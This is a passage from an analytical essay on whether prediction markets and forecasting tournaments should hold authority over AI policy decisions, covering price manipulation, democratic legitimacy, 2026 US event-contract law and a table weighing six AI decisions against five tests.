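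The index predicts which price changes will influence people, but the article doesn't measure whether they did. Nechepurenko also had no direct data on how concentrated the trading was, so he assumed a moderate level for all three events he examined. Earlier research he cites found that public forecasts have mixed effects on voters, and he thinks politicians, donors and journalists are more likely to respond. These groups matter most for an AI law because they decide whether to spend time and money on it.

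Influential platforms aren't always accurate either. Nechepurenko cites a comparison of platforms during the 2024 US election that found the most visible one was the least accurate. A company that wanted to make an AI law look hopeless would get more for its money by moving a price journalists quote than one only careful forecasters read.

A high price can also lead officials to prevent the event being forecast, which makes the price inaccurate. Suppose the chance of a major AI cyberattack is 30% if officials do nothing and 5% if they take precautions, which they will do only if a contract on the attack costs at least 20 cents. No price can then be accurate, because officials would reduce the risk to 5% if the price were 20 cents or more and leave it at 30% if the price were lower. Separate conditional markets for the risk with and without precautions would avoid this problem, since each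 price could be accurate whatever officials decided.

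## Who may let a market decide, and on which AI questions

Suppose a government had a decision market that nobody could manipulate, with prices that correctly measured each policy's effects. The owner of a small AI company that closed because of the approval rule could still ask what gave traders the right to decide. Their forecasting record would not fully answer that question, because it is about their authority.

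### Choosing the destination but not the route

The philosopher Thomas Christiano argues in *The Rule of the Many* (1996) that citizens can leave much of policy to people who know more and still govern themselves. Citizens decide what their society should aim for, and legislators, officials and experts work out how to achieve it. A passenger who tells a taxi driver where to go is likewise in charge of the trip, even if the driver picks the route.

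Futarchy divides the work in the same place, and it may make experts easier to check. Experts can quietly pursue their own aims, so in later work Christiano argues for politicians who know enough to question them and rival experts who can expose their mistakes. A market attracts rivals automatically, because anyone who distorts a price for their own ends gives other traders a chance to profit by correcting it, though those traders need enough money to do so.

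The Tony Blair Institute's *A Prediction (Worth Testing)* (2022) suggests that markets could also restore trust in government. It cites a Cambridge report in which 58% of people in democracies were dissatisfied with their democratic institutions, 10 percentage points more than in 1995. The paper calls for experiments, which seems right, since people who distrust ministers may distrust speculators just as much.

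The taxi comparison holds only if the passenger doesn't care about the route. Voters who want fewer AI-assisted attacks may still object to a policy that prevents them by monitoring every researcher's computer. They could add privacy to the welfare measure, but they would have to think of it before the market decided.

### Knowing better and being in charge

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund grants that some people know better than others what a government should do, but denies that this entitles them to rule. A doctor may know what a patient should eat without being entitled to choose the patient's meals. For Estlund, political authority needs a justification that all reasonable citizens could accept, and reasonable people disagree about who the experts are. He adds that a group selected for its knowledge may share unidentified biases, whose harm could outweigh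 the benefit of that knowledge.

A market partly meets Estlund's demand, because anyone can check how often contracts priced at 75 cents have paid out. A professor's judgment is much harder to check this way. But building such a record takes many resolved questions, and nobody has one for predicting how AI laws affect national welfare. People who have spare money and like to bet are also unrepresentative of the public, so they may well share biases that don't show up in their record on elections and sport.

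Unlike voters, traders also have unequal influence, because prices give more weight to the rich. Defenders can reply that this makes prices more accurate. But equal votes can pool information too, as Strnad explains using a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If each voter has a 55% chance of being right, and they judge independently, a majority of 101 voters will be right about 84% of the time and a majority of 1,001 about 99.9% of the time. (If each has only a 45% chance, the larger group will almost always be wrong.)

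Condorcet's theorem assumes there is a correct answer. Strnad points out that when there isn't one, a collective choice is at least partly a way of adding up preferences. Giving rich people more weight might be acceptable on a factual question if it improved the answer, but on a question of preference it just gives them more power.

Government agencies, unlike traders, have to explain their decisions. In 1983 the US Supreme Court overturned the repeal of a car-safety rule because the agency had not explained why it didn't simply require airbags. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US prediction markets, likewise had to give reasons when it proposed new rules for them in June 2026. Its proposal, *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), fills 66 pages of the Federal Register, and the public had 45 days to comment.

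A price of 62 cents comes with no such explanation. One trader may have bought because they thought the approval rule would prevent attacks, and another because they thought it would hurt foreign competitors. So the owner of the closed company can't find a mistaken assumption and ask someone to correct it.

No one would have to answer for a market's bad decision, either. Traders who were wrong lose money, but they may be anonymous, and they don't owe the people they harmed an explanation or a remedy.

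### Opaque models and revocable markets

Governments already rely on numbers that few people can explain. An official who closes schools because of an epidemic model may not understand its equations, so a defender of markets can fairly ask why relying on a price is any worse. One difference is that other experts can rerun the model with a different infection rate to see whether schools should still close, but nobody can rerun a market to see what the price would be if traders did not hold a particular belief. Forecasting tournaments are easier to examine than markets because organisers can require forecasters to give written reasons for their probabilities. An agency that has to justify its decisions should probably prefer a tournament even if a market is equally accurate.

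A stronger reply is that an elected legislature could adopt a market by law and repeal that law later. Legislatures have let central banks set interest rates on similar terms. The market's authority would come from the legislature, and voters would know whom to blame. This reply works less well for Hanson's full proposal, because representatives would control only the welfare measure.

The legislature also has to be able to manage without the market. An agency that dismissed its analysts ten years ago will have trouble making its own decisions again. But if legislators overrule the market whenever they dislike a price, traders will expect refunds and stop studying the questions. Legislators could avoid this by making any repeal apply only to future decisions.

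### Advice, triggers and binding rules

The authority a market needs depends on what officials do with its price. In one of the Tony Blair Institute's examples, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) could have opened a market on mask policy in February 2020. Contracts would have paid $1 if the CDC concluded a year later that recommending masks had been the better choice. The market would have been advisory, because the CDC would have been free to ignore the price. Citizens would only have had to trust officials to treat the price as evidence. But the CDC would have been judging its own decision, and officials who had ignored a high price would have had a motive to conclude that they were right.

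In another of the institute's examples, the market's result is binding. A school board has $10 million and three possible programmes, and wants to raise literacy scores by at least half a standard deviation, enough to move an average pupil ahead of about 69% of the previous year's pupils. Traders bet for two months on whether each programme would reach that target. The board must then adopt the programme whose contract trades at the highest price.

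Parents might not realise all that they were accepting. Suppose tutoring the weakest pupils has a 40% chance of raising the average by 0.6 standard deviations and otherwise does nothing, while tutoring everyone is certain to raise it by 0.4. The first programme's contract would trade at 40 cents and the second's near zero. The board would have to choose the first, although its expected gain is only 0.24. The traders would have priced both contracts correctly, but the board asked about reaching a target when it cared about the size of the gain.

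A trigger is a compromise between advice and a binding rule. A law could say that if forecasters put the chance of a major AI-enabled attack in the next year above 10%, the regulator must hold a hearing within 30 days and publish its reasons for acting or not acting. Citizens would have to accept the threshold and some false alarms, but a named official would still make the decision. Someone who pushed the market price up could force an unnecessary hearing but could not change the law. Traders could also hold the price down to avoid a hearing, so the regulator should be free to call one without a trigger.

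When a market's decision is binding, citizens must obey a rule that no official has defended, even if their representatives think it is a mistake. Holders of MetaDAO's token who dislike a decision can sell, but most people can't easily leave their country. Since AI systems now forecast about as well as the best humans on some benchmarks, they could come to do much of the trading. The rules meant to control AI systems might then depend partly on those systems' forecasts.

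### US law on event contracts

On December 4, 2026, the CFTC approved a final rule on event contracts, its name for the contracts that trade on prediction markets. *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (Gayed, 2026) reports that the agency had proposed in 2024 to ban all contracts involving terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or illegal activity. It withdrew that proposal in February 2026. The new rule lets the agency judge such contracts individually, and it covers a contract only if the payment depends on whether, or to what extent, one of these activities occurs.

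EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026) sets out the timetable. The CFTC must begin a review within 10 days of listing and notify the exchange of its concerns by day 15. It has until day 90 to forbid the contract, unless the exchange agrees to an extension. If the agency issues no order, the contract can stay listed. The CFTC will consider whether the contract helps people hedge risks or discover prices, and the risks of manipulation, disputed settlement and misuse of confidential information. It expects to find that the overwhelming majority of contracts that settle directly on terrorism, assassination or war are contrary to the public interest. The rule takes effect 60 days after publication.

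A contract on whether Congress will pass the approval law seems to fall outside the rule. But the CFTC could review a contract on a $10 billion cyberattack, because the contract would pay out on a crime. The agency would probably forbid a contract on whether terrorists will use AI to start an epidemic. An AI regulator would especially want both of these forecasts.

Congress may go further. On November 19, the Senate passed the DEATH BETS Act, whose sponsors include Adam Schiff, the senator behind the MONITOR Act on AI approval. The House still has to vote. Grigera Naón (2026), in *Senate passes first-ever prediction market bill as Democrats turn up heat*, reports that the bill would ban contracts on terrorism, assassination, war, US military operations or an individual's death, including contracts that depend mainly on someone's death without mentioning it. A regulator could probably still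 ask forecasters about deadly AI accidents through a tournament that gives prizes for accuracy, because it lists no contracts for trading.

The courts have not settled who regulates these exchanges. The CFTC says that Congress gave it exclusive jurisdiction, which would override state gambling laws. A federal appeals court sided with Kalshi in April 2026 (Grigera Naón, *Prediction market exec says gambling fight could reach Supreme Court by June*, 2026). In August, another sided with Nevada and ruled that trading Kalshi's sports contracts is gambling (CBS News, *Court hands U.S. states a win*, 2026).

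New Jersey then asked the Supreme Court to decide (NPR, *New Jersey asks Supreme Court to resolve fight over Kalshi's future*, 2026). Thirty-nine states and the District of Columbia urged the court to take the case (Tupikova, *39 States, the Cabazon Band and the NFL Ask the Supreme Court*, 2026). By November 9, three appeals courts had split two to one and Utah had charged Kalshi and its founders with felonies (Vladeck, *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess*, 2026). The CFTC had sued Utah the day before the charges to stop the state from enforcing its gambling laws against Kalshi. The dispute is mainly about sports, but if the states win broadly, an exchange might need each state's permission to list a contract on AI policy.

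Several bills would restrict betting by officials. *New bill would ban lawmakers, their families from betting on prediction markets* (Revell, 2026) describes a June proposal that covers bets on policy and elections. A House committee advanced a partial ban that month (Roll Call, 2026, *House panel advances partial prediction market ban*). A newer bill would bar the president, members of Congress and Supreme Court justices from prediction markets (Tupikova, 2026, *Crow, Levin Unveil Bill Barring Officials From Prediction Markets*). House Democrats, who will control the chamber from January, want to heavily restrict federal officials' bets (Schneid, 2026, *Democrats Are Pledging to Crack Down on Trading in Washington*).

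Such bans make sense, since a legislator could bet on an amendment and then vote for it. But they would also block one of the ways Hanson suggested to get officials' private test results into prices, which would make selection bias harder to avoid.

No government appears to have tied a decision on AI policy to a market price or a tournament forecast. The European code of practice comes closest, but it is voluntary, and the developers make the forecasts themselves. Public bodies have shown more interest in markets on the economy. The CFTC's June proposal cites a 2026 paper by Anthony Diercks, Jared Dean Katz and Jonathan Wright in a Federal Reserve series. They suggest that Kalshi's prices may reflect the range of plausible outcomes better than surveys or traditional derivatives do.

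### Five tests and six decisions

Before giving a market or forecast any authority over a decision, a government could ask five questions. Do the people affected agree on the goal? Can someone check the outcome soon enough to pay forecasters? Do the forecasts estimate what the policy would cause? Does the government have the resources to resist manipulation? Could it reverse a mistake?

If people disagree about the goal, a binding market would settle a dispute over values while appearing to settle one over facts. The price may be wrong if nobody can check the outcome, if the forecasts don't measure the decision's effects, or if manipulation is cheap. A wrong price does more harm when the government can't reverse the decision. The table applies these tests to six decisions about AI.

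| Decision | Agreed goal | Checkable in time | Measures effects | Can resist manipulation | Reversible | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between safeguards | Yes, within set limits | Yes | Yes, with random tests | Yes | Yes | Binding shortlist |
| Setting a date for a capability review | Mostly | Yes | Not needed | Mostly | Yes | Trigger |
| Allocating safety grants | Partly | Partly | With a lottery | Partly | Mostly | Advice |
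| Requiring approval before release | No | Too slowly | No | Doubtful | Partly | Advice on the facts |
| Fixing an acceptable level of catastrophic risk | No | No | No | No | No | None |
| Granting AI systems moral or legal standing | No | Only some effects | No | Doubtful | Partly | Advice on legal effects |

### Where a forecast could have some authority

Suppose a regulator wants AI companies to block requests for help with break-ins and has 20 safeguards to choose from. Officials first decide that a safeguard may refuse at most 1% of legitimate requests. They should defend that limit publicly, because it is a value judgment about how much inconvenience to accept to prevent attacks. People who disagree about much else can then agree that the best safeguard is the one that blocks the most attacks within the limit.

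Testers could measure this in weeks, but suppose they can test only four of the 20 candidates. The regulator could open a market on all 20, test the two with the highest prices and two others chosen at random, and adopt the one that tests best. Each of the other 18 would have a one-in-nine chance of being tested, so the exchange would multiply payments on those by nine to keep traders interested in them. A company could get its own product tested by betting on it, but the bet would not change the test result. The regulator could publish the test results to justify its choice, and replace the safeguard later if a better one became available. If there were only two candidates, it could test both without a market.

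For a capability review, the regulator needs to know when a model will be able to break into a company's network without human help. Forecasters would be predicting an event, not a policy's effect, so selection bias doesn't arise. If independent testers try the task every three months, forecasters will soon find out whether they were right.

Suppose an unnecessary review costs $2 million, and being unprepared when the capability arrives costs $50 million. An early review is then worth holding if the capability has more than a 4% chance of arriving before the next scheduled review. Officials might set the trigger lower, because forecasters have often underestimated AI progress. Someone also has to decide what counts as being unprepared and what it would cost, but an error would mostly make the review a little early or late.

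A developer could try to hold the price below 4% by selling contracts, although it would lose money on them if the capability arrived. The law could limit the damage by letting forecasts bring a review forward but never postpone it. It should also specify what happens if the regulator misses its deadline. Under the CFTC's new rule, a contract stays on the market if the agency issues no order in time, and the same default for AI would leave a dangerous model on sale.

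Grants are harder because researchers disagree about what would make AI safer. Suppose a public fund has $50 million and 200 applications. Someone worried about misuse and someone worried about losing control of AI would rank the applications differently even if they agreed on what each project would discover. The fund could have a panel score the projects after two years and let traders forecast the scores, but the prices would then depend on who was on the panel.

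The fund would also need to know what each grant added, which Optimism's market on grants did not cover. It could find out by holding a lottery among applications near the cutoff and comparing the winners with the losers. Markets on 200 separate applications would be small, so applicants could move prices cheaply. Staff should therefore make most of the decisions and treat the forecasts as advice. They could distribute $5 million by market price alone and compare the results with those of their own choices over several rounds. A poor grant would waste money, but the fund could do better in later rounds.

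### Decisions that need a legislature

The rule that would require approval before release does badly on all five tests. People disagree about how to weigh its costs and benefits, and these would take years to appear. Selection bias could make a good rule look harmful, and Congress could hardly decide by lottery to avoid that bias. A developer could bet against the rule at little cost. Congress could repeal a bad law, but research groups that had closed might not reopen. If Congress wrongly rejected the rule, nobody could recall a dangerous model after its developer had published the files needed to run it.

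Congress could still ask forecasters how long approval would take, what share of dangerous models examiners would catch, and how many companies would move abroad. It could then debate openly whether the gain in safety was worth the delay. The law could also require a new vote if forecasters expected the average approval to take more than six months.

Forecasters cannot discover what level of catastrophic risk is acceptable. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of sudden death that people living near a plant already faced from other accidents. The commissioners had to choose that figure, though engineers could estimate whether a reactor met it.

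Suppose a government proposed limiting the risk of an AI disaster that would kill ten million people to one chance in 10,000 each year. This would allow an average of 1,000 deaths a year. Forecasters could try to estimate whether a policy would keep the risk below the limit, although they would have no good way to check their estimates. They could not determine by forecasting whether 1,000 deaths a year was too many, or whether people who gained little from AI should have to bear the risk. A market could predict what limit a citizens' panel would choose, but convening the panel would be simpler. A legislature could tighten a limit that proved too loose, but it could not reverse the deaths from a disaster that had already happened.

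The welfare measure depends on whether AI systems should have moral or legal standing. Suppose legal protection for AI systems would lower people's welfare by 0.02 and raise the systems' welfare by 0.05. The market will approve protection only if the formula gives the systems more than 40% of the weight it gives people. The representatives who set that weight would therefore decide the question before anyone traded.

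Legal standing is a partial exception, because a legislature can grant it for practical reasons, as it does for companies. Forecasters could estimate how many lawsuits would follow, or whether developers would avoid liability by blaming their systems. Those forecasts would be useful advice, but they would not show whether the systems deserve protection. A legislature could withdraw standing it had granted by mistake, though developers who relied on it would resist. If it wrongly refused protection, it could not undo the suffering in the meantime. Futarchy would give the AI systems no say in the goal or the policy, because they would have no vote on the formula and usually no money of their own to bet.
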